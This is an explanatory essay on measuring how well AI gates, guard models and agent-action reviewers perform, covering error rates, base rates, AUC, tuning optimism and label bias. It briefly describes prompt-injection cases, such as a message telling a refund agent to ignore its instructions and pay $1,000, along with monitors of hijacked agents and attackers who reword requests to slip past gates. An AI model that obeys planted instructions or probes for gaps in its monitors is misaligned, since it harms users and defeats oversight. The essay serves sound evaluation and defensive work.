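# Held-out and adversarial test sets for validating AI decision and gating policies

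## What is a gating policy, and what does a test of one measure?

A gating policy, or gate, is a rule or model that decides whether an AI system's input, output or action may go ahead. It can allow a case, block it or pass it to a person. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes how companies place gates on both sides of a chatbot, one to screen what users send in and one to screen what the model sends back. AI agents are language models that act through tools such as mail clients, payment services and file systems. A gate can also check an action that an agent proposes before the agent carries it out.

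In many products a person does that job, but frequent prompts tire people out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Fatigue may explain that rate, but so may a stream of mostly harmless commands.

Any gate can err by letting through a case it should have blocked or by blocking a case it should have let through. A test of a gate estimates how often it will make each error on new cases.

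### What gates look like

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that proposes refunds and a gate that checks each proposal before any money moves. Some proposals are improper because the customer has already been refunded, the return window has closed, or the agent has obeyed a command slipped into the customer's message. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* illustrates its chapter on safeguards with an attack much like the last of these, a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

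The simplest gate is a list of written rules. In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the developer writes a rule that permits the refund tool for amounts under $1,000, and the software denies any action that no rule permits. The developer then requests a $500 refund, which is allowed, and a $2,000 refund, which is denied. These results show that the software enforces the rule, but not that the rule is a good one, since it would also allow a $400 refund to a customer who has already been refunded.

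A classifier with a threshold gives each case a numerical score and blocks the case when the score is above a fixed value, the threshold. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several classifiers to recognise agents that had followed planted instructions. One was a logistic regression on how often the agent called each tool, plus ten features of its behaviour such as the length of the run. They set its threshold so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data. A language model can also produce the score. Models built like Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, write "safe" or "unsafe" as their first word, and *TWGuard* (2026) turns the probability of that word into a score.

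Newer guard models read the policy along with the case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two open-weight models that label content according to a policy the user supplies. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents. Its model takes a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of what an agent did, and returns an explanation with a list of the rules the agent broke. Sending a document can break one company's policy and comply with another's, so the correct answer depends on both the policy and the case. If a team rewrites the policy text, the old test results don't measure how the gate performs under the new text.

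In practice companies chain these forms together and put a person at the end. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. When the agent wants to do something outside it, a second model reads a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies. After a denial, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user, and three denials in a row interrupt the agent's turn. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, and 3 of those denials ended with a question to the user. Anyone who tests only the reviewing model is therefore testing the handling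 of 720 actions, and a harmful action inside the sandbox never reaches it. (Claude Code has a comparable gate, called auto mode.)

The shop could also build such a chain, with a limit on the refund amount, then a model that reads the order history, then an employee for large refunds. OpenAI names large refunds as a case for human oversight.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds and 100 of them are improper. To know that, somebody has to have judged each one. The judgement that a tester treats as correct is the reference label. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the gate only allow or block. The table that sets its decisions against the reference labels is the confusion matrix:

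| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Proper refunds | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of improper refunds that the gate allows, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Its complement, 90%, is called recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of proper refunds that the gate blocks, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. A shop manager who reviews the blocked refunds will also care about precision, the share of them that are improper, here 90 of 288, or 31%.

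If the gate can also send cases to a person, the table needs another column, and the tester has to decide how to count those cases. If they all count as stopped, a gate that sends every case to a person has a miss rate of zero.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure here. The gate gets 9,792 of 10,000 decisions right, or 97.9%, while a gate that allows everything gets 9,900 right, or 99%. The second gate scores higher because improper refunds are so rare that missing all of them lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while the working gate's false alarms lower it by nearly two.

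Precision is also inadequate on its own. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model built around a fixed list of harms, on DynaBench, a test of user-written policies. Every violation the model reported was real, giving it 100% precision, but it found only 2.25% of the violations. A gate that rarely blocks can easily have high precision, so a reader needs both error rates.

### The base rate

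The base rate is the share of cases reaching the gate that should be blocked. In the example it is 1%. If it fell tenfold, to 0.1%, the same 100 improper refunds would be among 100,000 cases. The same gate would still block 90 of them, but it would also block 2% of the 99,900 proper refunds, or 1,998. Only 90 of its 2,088 blocks, about 4%, would be correct.

With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

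share of blocks that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

It is easier to see what is going on in terms of odds. The odds that a block is right are (1 − m)/f multiplied by b/(1 − b). The refund gate's ratio (1 − m)/f is 0.90/0.02, or 45, and it belongs to the gate at its present threshold. The other factor belongs to the traffic. At a base rate of 1% the odds are 45 × 1/99, a little under one right block for every two wrong ones. Here is the same gate at four base rates:

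| Base rate | Blocks that are right | Accuracy of the gate | Accuracy of allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 94.0% | 50% |
| 8% | 80% | 97.4% | 92% |
| 1% | 31% | 97.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

Test sets tend to fall near the top of this table and live traffic near the bottom. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. Some newer work corrects for this difference. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by language models, recomputes precision at a base rate of 8% and treats a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. The refund gate would meet that standard at a base rate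 of 8% but fall far short of it at 1%.

The popular F1 score also depends on the share of unsafe cases in the test set, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and precision changes with that share. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three test sets, including ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and XSTest, where 200 of 450 are unsafe. With its error rates unchanged, the refund gate would score 0.83 on a set with ToxicChat's mix and 0.94 on one with XSTest's. A similar gap between two published F1 scores may therefore come entirely from the test sets rather than the gates.

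The formula assumes that only the proportion of bad cases changes and that the acceptable cases stay the same. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision ranged from 4% to 12% depending on which harmless runs were included. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the acceptable cases used to measure it.

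### AUC and a single threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more improper refunds but also blocks more proper ones, and raising it does the reverse. To judge the scores independently of any threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC, often written AUROC), which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives a small example, using a scale on which the safer model should score higher. It compares ten runs of a safe model with ten runs of a copy stripped of its refusals, which makes 100 pairs. One safe run scored within the altered model's range, and the AUC was 0.98, which means about two pairs were in the wrong order.

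The AUC does not depend on the base rate either, which makes it convenient for comparing scoring methods across test sets. But a gate runs at one threshold, and the AUC averages over all of them, including unusable ones that would block half of all proper refunds. When bad cases are rare, only thresholds with very few false alarms are practical, and two gates with the same AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), every detector trained on labelled examples had an AUC above 0.96, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful requests they caught differed by up to 34 percentage points from one language model to another.

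In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, two versions of the same monitor had nearly equal AUCs but very different false-alarm rates. The monitor was AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, which uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the Claude figure rests on a coarse score, the number of steps flagged. Under the monitor's own decision rule, both versions caught close to 90% of hijacked runs, but the Llama version flagged 17% of harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 4%. At a 2% attack rate, about 10% of the Llama version's alerts would be correct, compared with 32% of the Claude version's.

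A rule list like the one in the AWS tutorial produces no score, so its test yields one miss rate and one false-alarm rate.

### Which cases the numbers come from

All of these measures can be computed on any set of labelled cases, but their meaning depends on how the set was put together, and four kinds of set matter.

The tuning set contains the cases that people used to write, train, prompt or adjust the gate. If the shop's engineers read 2,000 old refunds while drafting the policy text, those refunds are the tuning set. A score on them shows whether the gate does what its makers intended on cases they had in mind. It usually overestimates how well the gate will do on new cases, by an amount that statisticians call optimism.

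A calibration set is used only to set the threshold. The engineers might set aside another 1,000 refunds and choose the threshold score so that the gate blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, if the shop will accept that rate of false alarms.

The held-out set measures how often the finished gate errs on new cases from the same source. These cases must not have influenced any choice about the gate before it is scored on them. Feng and colleagues kept their 1,000 test examples out of both stages of training and out of the choice between saved versions of the model, a step that is easy to forget. They also kept related variants of a case on the same side of the split. If an engineer reads the gate's errors on the held-out refunds and then edits the policy text, those refunds become part of the tuning set.

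An adversarial set consists of cases written or selected because they are hard. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly destroys a file, and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A gate that blocks everything would fail on the twins. Such a set shows which tricks or confusions defeat the gate. Its builders chose to make half of the cases dangerous, so that share does not reflect daily use. Because the cases are hard, a miss rate of 30% on them would not mean that the gate misses 30% of the dangerous commands in daily use.

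Teams often need both kinds of evidence. Trębacz and colleagues measured approval rates on real internal traffic and catch rates on largely synthetic dangerous actions, because real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure catch rates reliably. That seems sensible to me, but calculating the share of denials that are correct from these two figures also requires the base rate of dangerous actions.

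### Three meanings of "generalises"

People who say a gate generalises may mean that it handles new cases of the same kind. Testing it on a random held-out sample of last month's refunds gives good evidence of that, as long as next month's refunds are similar.

They may instead mean that it handles new kinds of case. For example, if the shop starts selling gift cards or gives its agent a tool for store credit, the gate receives proposals unlike any in the tuning set. This difference between the cases used to tune a gate and the cases it faces is called distribution shift. A random sample of the old traffic contains no gift cards, so a score on it doesn't measure how well the gate handles them. To measure that, the tester has to deliberately keep a whole kind of case out of the tuning set or bring in cases from elsewhere.

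Or they may mean that the gate holds up against people who adapt their cases to get past it. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, eight tested some limited form of shift, and only one included attackers who adapt.

The refund gate's 10% miss rate on improper refunds gives little assurance if customers can retry. If a customer makes ten attempts, rewording the request each time, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, which can make the problem worse, because a customer who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%.

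## Why does a policy score higher on the cases it was tuned on?

The shop's gate will probably do better on the 2,000 refunds in its tuning set than on next month's, even if the customers and products stay the same. The engineers kept whatever wording worked on those 2,000 cases, and some of it worked only because of the particular cases that happened to be in the set.

The expected size of this gap is the optimism. Write D for the tuning set, g(D) for the gate a team ends up with after tuning on D, and S for a score such as accuracy. Then

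optimism = E[ S(g(D), on D) − S(g(D), on fresh cases from the same source) ]

The E stands for an average over all the tuning sets the team might have drawn. Optimism therefore describes a tuning procedure, and a particular gate can by luck score lower on its tuning set than on fresh cases. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that teams should report the average of the second term, which is the score they can expect on fresh data if they run their tuning procedure and deploy the result.

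### The luck of the winning version

If a team fixes a single prompt before looking at any cases, the measured accuracy has no optimism. It may be above or below the true accuracy (the share of decisions the prompt would get right over endless new cases), but the errors average out to zero.

When a team scores several versions of a policy on the same cases and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the winner's true accuracy. The winner scores at least as high as the version that is truly best. On average, the truly best version's score equals its true accuracy, which is at least as high as the winner's true accuracy. So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its own true accuracy, and strictly higher whenever luck can change which version wins.

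If twenty prompt versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and the team scores each on 200 cases, the standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version should score about 94%. Its expected score on 200 fresh cases is still 90%, because the four-point lead was luck. Testing 100 versions increases the expected top score only slightly, to about 95%. Adding cases has a larger effect. With 2,000 cases and twenty versions, the best should score about 91%.

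The calculation assumes the versions make their errors independently, which real ones rarely do. Twenty drafts of one prompt share most of their wording and tend to fail on the same hard cases, so their scores rise and fall together. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it from 4 points to about 1.8.

It also assumes that no version is better than another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that drops this assumption. On a fresh set of selection cases, the winner's score overstates its true quality by

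(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the 1.87 from above (for twenty versions), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences in quality. With twenty equal versions h² is zero, σ is the standard error, and the formula gives the same 4 points. If instead the true accuracies vary around 90% as much as luck does, h² is one half and σ is 3.0 points. The winner then shows about 95.6% and has a true accuracy of about 92.8%. Picking the best version was still worthwhile, since it gained 2.8 points. The mistake would be to quote the 95.6%.

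A team that changes one sentence at a time and keeps each change that raises the score is also selecting. If an edit truly lowers the score by 2 points and the measured change has a standard error of 2 points, the edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, by the same paper's calculation, the measurement is too high by about 3 points on average, so the team records a gain of about 1 point for an edit that made the policy 2 points worse.

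### A rule list that memorises

In the extreme case, the tuning score carries no information about how the policy will do on new cases. Suppose the shop starts with a gate that allows everything, and 20 of the 2,000 old refunds are improper. After each miss, an engineer adds a rule that blocks that order number. After 20 rules, the gate makes no mistakes on the tuning set. Next month's refunds have new order numbers, so the gate allows all of them, and its miss rate is 100%.

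Nobody would write those rules on purpose, but a patch such as "block refunds over $180 for headphones ordered on a Sunday" isn't much better if it was written to fix a single error. Prompts can overfit too. *TextReg* (2026) describes automatic prompt optimisation in which training error falls while the gap between performance on the training data and on other data widens. The prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that fit particular samples. Such a prompt may still do well on held-out cases from the original source but fail on harder or slightly different tasks.

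A patched rule can be good, but its score on the case that prompted the patch doesn't show whether it is, because a bad rule can fix that case too.

### Tuning that nobody calls tuning

Most teams know that training a model on the test cases is wrong. They are more likely to use those cases by mistake in steps that don't feel like training.

A team that picks a threshold after looking at the results is choosing among as many versions of the gate as there are possible thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same decisions, so this choice still inflates the score, but by less than choosing among that many unrelated gates would.

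Rewriting a prompt after reading the errors is also tuning, even though the model's parameters never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares it to choosing settings in classical machine learning. The guide recommends keeping separate cases for the final evaluation because the researcher's choice of prompt would otherwise bias the estimate, not because the model might learn the development cases.

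Dropping "unclear" cases can bias the result as much as either. The refund gate in the earlier example missed 10 of 100 improper refunds. If the team rereads only those ten and removes four as unclear, the miss rate falls from 10% to 6.3% (6 of 96) with no change to the gate. The 90 correct blocks probably included unclear cases too, but the team didn't reread those. A reviewer who judges all 100 cases without seeing the gate's decisions avoids this bias, though the result then applies only to clear cases.

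A team can also compute accuracy, F1, recall and AUC, then report only the most flattering one. Each figure may be correct, but choosing among them based on the results can make the policy look better than it is, as other kinds of selection do.

### How large the effect is

Medical researchers have long studied the threshold problem, because a blood test or questionnaire also needs a cut-off between "positive" and "negative". Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated diagnostic studies of different sizes and chose the cut-off in each that maximised the Youden index, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. When the true miss and false-alarm rates were both 16%, the apparent rates were both about 10% in studies of 40 people and about 14% in studies of 200.

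The chosen cut-off can also vary widely from sample to sample. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021) drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes from a database of 13,255 records on a questionnaire for depression after childbirth. In samples of 100 people, the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 points. A shop that sets its threshold on 100 refunds may therefore get a bad threshold as well as an inflated score.

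Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*. They trained nine image classifiers to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick children and the share of healthy children classified correctly. When they chose thresholds on 770 validation images from patients outside the training set, the classifiers averaged 0.787 on the 618 official test images. When they chose thresholds on the test labels themselves, which they did only to measure the gap, the average was 0.083 higher, at 0.870.

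Optimism doesn't explain all of that gap. Leeflang and colleagues found only about two points of optimism with 200 people, so luck in choosing a single threshold on 618 cases could not account for eight. Vangala and colleagues also set the threshold without using test labels, by matching the share of images called pneumonia to an assumed share of sick children. This reached 0.863, which recovers 92% of the gap. They conclude that the old threshold was in the wrong place because the test images differ from the training images (thresholds on new kinds of case have their own section below). Whatever the cause, a reported score of 0.870 would depend on knowing the answers in advance.

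The standard study of the same problem in machine learning is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. It compared two protocols on 13 benchmark datasets, using a classifier with only two adjustable settings. The first protocol chose the settings once, using all the data, and then estimated the error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the cases and tests on the rest. The second chose the settings again in each round of cross-validation, without the cases kept for testing. The first protocol gave a lower estimated error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On many of the datasets, this difference was about as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

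This kind of bias can also change which classifier looks best. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers under a strict protocol and found almost no difference between them. When they evaluated one of them under a looser protocol that was common at the time, it scored significantly better than the other two. A company comparing two vendors' gates has the same problem if one vendor has already tuned on the test cases.

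Tuning can also make a classifier worse while its tuning score improves. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot replaced a single setting with a separate one for each input variable. On eight of the 13 datasets, the tuning score improved but the error on new cases rose. On a heart-disease dataset, that error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. With so many settings to adjust, the search found combinations that fit chance patterns in the sample.

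In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models on tasks in law, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and privacy. Over the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases, which were used both to guide the rewriting and to choose prompts. On held-out cases it rose by 5.2 points, about a third less. The gap was widest on a task of judging whether a statement counts as hearsay in US law, where one prompt went from 19 to 24 correct answers on 25 validation cases, but only from 35 to 36 on 49 test cases.

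Mitra and Mahmud also measured what happens when test cases leak into tuning. In a separate run on the hearsay task, a prompt optimised without the 64 test cases got 47 of them right (73%). A new prompt, optimised with those same cases as feedback, got 61 right (95%). Each test was small and used one random seed, so the individual figures are rough, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a difference of 14 cases.

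Small development sets can hide real differences as well as produce false ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but they differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out cases. With 24 cases and an accuracy of 67%, the standard error is nearly 10 points, so the tie gave almost no information about which prompt was better.

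Prompt optimisation can still improve performance on new cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others that shared no topic with them. The average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), prompts picked on a small slice of cases kept a median lead of 1.7 points over the average candidate on unused cases. However, scores on the slice were only weakly correlated with scores on unused cases, with a median correlation of 0.20.

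The effect can also be tiny. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. The winning prompts' scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, but part of that gap arose because the reference describes a random mixture of the shortlisted prompts rather than the winner alone. Compared with the fresh-data score of the rule that deploys the winner, the winning scores had an average error of 0.22 points. That fits the formula above, which gives small values when the cases are many or the candidates are few and similar. The amount of optimism depends on how many versions a team tried, how different they were and how many cases it used, so I would not assume a fixed discount for it.

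### Getting a fair estimate

The simplest remedy is to set cases aside before tuning starts, freeze the gate, and score it on them once. The model version, the prompt, the threshold, the rule for excluding unclear cases and the metric must all be frozen, preferably in writing. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, separates its cases this way. Its prompt optimiser used 200 development cases, and the reported results come from 831 others. The optimised prompt did better than the original on those 831 cases, but it didn't bring a small model up to the level of the frontier models.

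A single frozen test removes the upward bias from tuning, but not the chance error. A gate with a true accuracy of 90% will score between about 86% and 94% on most sets of 200 cases. The team also can't use the test cases for tuning, which is a problem when it has only a few dozen improper refunds, and it needs new test cases if it edits the gate after seeing the result.

Nested cross-validation lets every case serve for both purposes, though never in the same round. With the twenty prompts and 200 cases from before, it works like this:

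1. Divide the 200 cases at random into ten parts of 20.
2. Put one part aside and choose the best of the twenty prompts on the other 180 cases.
3. Score that prompt on the 20 cases put aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other nine parts, choosing again from the start each time.
5. Average the ten scores.

Since all twenty prompts have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected average is 90%, not 94%. If the team also trains a model or adjusts settings, it does so inside step 2, usually with a second cross-validation on the 180 cases. This inner loop gives the method its name. Ordinary cross-validation fails if the team makes its choice before dividing the cases. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that resampling can't measure the effect of a selection made outside it.

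The ten rounds may pick ten different prompts, so the average score measures the team's way of choosing a prompt rather than the one prompt it finally deploys. Each round also uses slightly fewer cases than the final tuning will, so the estimate tends to be slightly too low. More seriously, a computer has to be able to repeat the whole tuning process, because an engineer who has read all 200 cases can't forget the 20 held out in each round and write the prompt again.

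Nested cross-validation also doesn't help with cases from elsewhere. Vangala and colleagues deliberately built a pneumonia classifier that received only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions and size, and nothing of the X-ray itself. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images, but 0.496 on the official test images, about the same as guessing. The sick and healthy children's files had evidently been processed differently in the training collection, and any random split of that collection would have kept this difference in both parts.

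The bootstrap correction takes another route. It estimates the optimism and subtracts it from the tuning score:

1. Tune the gate on all n cases and record its score on them.
2. Draw n cases at random from the same set, returning each case after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole tuning process on this new sample.
4. Score the resulting gate on the new sample and on the original set, and note the difference.
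5. Do this a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the score in step 1.

The new sample is meant to relate to the original set roughly as the original set relates to the world. Every case can be used in the final tuning, which makes the method attractive for small datasets. Like nested cross-validation, it needs a tuning process that a computer can repeat, and it can't correct for new kinds of case.

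The bootstrap correction is also too small when a gate memorises its cases. On average, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original cases. With the rule list that blocks improper refunds by order number, each new list misses none of the improper refunds in its own sample and about 37% of those in the original set, because it still blocks the ones it was built from. The corrected miss rate is therefore 37%, when the true rate is 100%. A common variant scores each new gate only on the cases that its sample left out. This gives the correct 100% for the rule list, but it tends to overstate the miss rate of a gate that generalises from its cases, because each new gate is built from only about 63% of the original cases.

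## What goes wrong when the labels come from the gate or its author?

Holding out test cases keeps overfitting from inflating the results, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If the gate allows an improper refund and the held-out set labels that refund as proper, the test counts the mistake as a correct decision.

Labelling errors make a gate look better than it is when the gate shares them. This can happen because the policy's author also labels the test, because one language model labels both the tuning and the test cases, or because the gate determines which outcomes anyone sees. Labelling errors unrelated to the gate usually make a good gate look worse, because they turn some of its correct decisions into apparent mistakes.

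### The author of the policy labels the test

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. The engineer who writes the gate's policy text takes this to mean 30 days from delivery, and later labels 10,000 held-out refunds with the same reading. Of these refunds, 100 are improper under the shop's rule, including 20 for items returned after the shop's deadline but before the engineer's. The gate allows all 20 and blocks 72 of the other 80. The miss rate is 8 of 80, or 10%, by the engineer's labels, but 28 of 100, or 28%, by the shop's rule. Labelling another 10,000 refunds in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

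A second labeller can catch such a misreading if they did not write the policy and can't see the gate's decisions. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, and people to check its verdicts. Their form displayed the model's verdict, which the paper acknowledges biases their answers towards it. The same bias can arise when a gate sends a refund to an employee with a recommendation to block it, and the employee's decision later becomes the reference label.

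The second labeller may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first. Writing a fuller standard before labelling starts helps prevent this. It should include which day the 30 days start and what to do when the order record is incomplete. The person responsible for the shop's refund rules, not the engineer, should approve it. Settling these points after seeing the gate's decisions can introduce the same bias as dropping unclear cases.

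Teams often report how frequently two labellers agree, but when improper refunds are rare that figure is high almost automatically. Suppose two employees label the same 1,000 refunds, each calls 20 of them improper, and only 10 are on both lists. They agree on 980 refunds, or 98%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement they would reach by chance if each handed out the same number of "improper" labels at random:

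κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, so kappa is 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kappa better reflects how little the two lists have in common, but it can't detect a mistake that both people make. If the engineer trained both employees, they may agree perfectly and both be wrong that the 30 days start at delivery. The disagreements are often more useful than the statistic because they show which cases the written standard doesn't settle.

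A labelling scheme can also leave out a whole kind of error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. A language model graded its test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. Over 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or order confirmation and filed 113 of them under tone, because no category fitted. None of the notes affected the automatic pass/fail result, which depended only on crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed checks. All 100 conversations in one batch passed, so using that result as the reference label would have missed the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed.

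Testers can sometimes avoid judgement by deriving the label from how they built the case. The shop can create a test order, enter a refund on it, and have a simulated customer ask for a second refund. The label "improper" then follows from the record. Wu and colleagues' paired tasks work this way, because one tool in each pair actually destroys a file. AmPermBench, a benchmark for a coding agent's permission gate, also labels by rule.

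Mechanical labels are easy to produce and repeatable, but they describe the planned scenario, and the agent may do something else. If it offers the customer a replacement instead of a second refund, the label no longer fits the action. And if the engineer who misread the deadline also writes the script that compares the dates, the script will contain the same error.

### One language model labels both sets

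Labelling thousands of cases by hand is expensive, so teams often use a large language model instead. If the same model labels both the tuning set and the held-out set, the score measures how closely the gate's decisions match that model's labels.

Suppose the labelling model is wrong on 5% of refunds, and the gate agrees with it on 97% of the held-out ones. The gate's true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, depending on which of the two is right in the 3% of cases where they disagree. A gate trained on the model's labels will have learned many of the model's mistakes, so its accuracy is probably close to 92%. A perfect gate would score only 95% on this test, lower than the 97% scored by the gate that copies the model's mistakes.

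Related models can produce a similar bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the model that writes the training data and the model that judges the result are the same, one is derived from the other, or both belong to one family. For the main experiment, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained small "student" models on each set of answers and had the three large models judge the students against each other.

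Their measure compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the rates that it and a second judge give that student. If the student wins 60% of contests under its own judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and its own judge's figure is 20% above it. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, this excess averaged 24% for one kind of student and 28% for another. With Llama and Gemini it was 16% and 22%, but with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. So a team can't assume the bias is either present or absent. The measure also shows only that the judges favor their own students relative to each other, not which verdicts people would agree with.

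This experiment was about answer quality, so its percentages don't carry over to a guard model's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Li and colleagues found that subjective questions were affected most, so a gate that checks dates is probably less exposed than one that decides whether a customer is "abusing" the returns policy. The catalogue study, where the judge checked the factual matter of whether a title exists, fits this pattern. The judge understated the rate it was estimating by about 4 points for each of the four recommenders, including the one from its own vendor. However, the human labels used in this comparison came from the form that displayed the judge's verdict, so they could have hidden some of the judge's errors.

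Labeling the test cases with another developer's model reduces the risk, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the cases blind and to measure the model's errors against their labels.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Human labels also let a team correct the model judge's count of bad actions. Suppose 1% of the actions that a gate allowed are bad, and the judge flags 90% of bad actions (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of acceptable ones (its specificity). Among 10,000 allowed actions, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so it reports a rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate.

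In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%. Without the correction, the rate measured with this judge is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%.

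The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the specificity is 96%, the same reported rate of 5.85% implies a true rate of 2.2%. If it is 94%, the formula gives a negative rate. A sample of 200 acceptable actions is too small to distinguish these possibilities, because it leaves a standard error of 1.5 percentage points on the specificity.

Lee and colleagues derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. When bad actions are rare and the judge has screened a very large number of cases, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity:

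standard error ≈ √[specificity × (1 − specificity) / m] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here m is the number of acceptable actions that people have labelled. With m = 200, the standard error is about 1.8 points, on a rate of 1%. With m = 10,000, it is about 0.25 points. But if people label 10,000 randomly chosen actions, they can calculate the share that are bad directly, with a standard error of 0.1 points. So when bad actions are rare, the judge in this example makes the estimate worse. The correction is more useful when bad actions are common or the judge seldom raises a false alarm.

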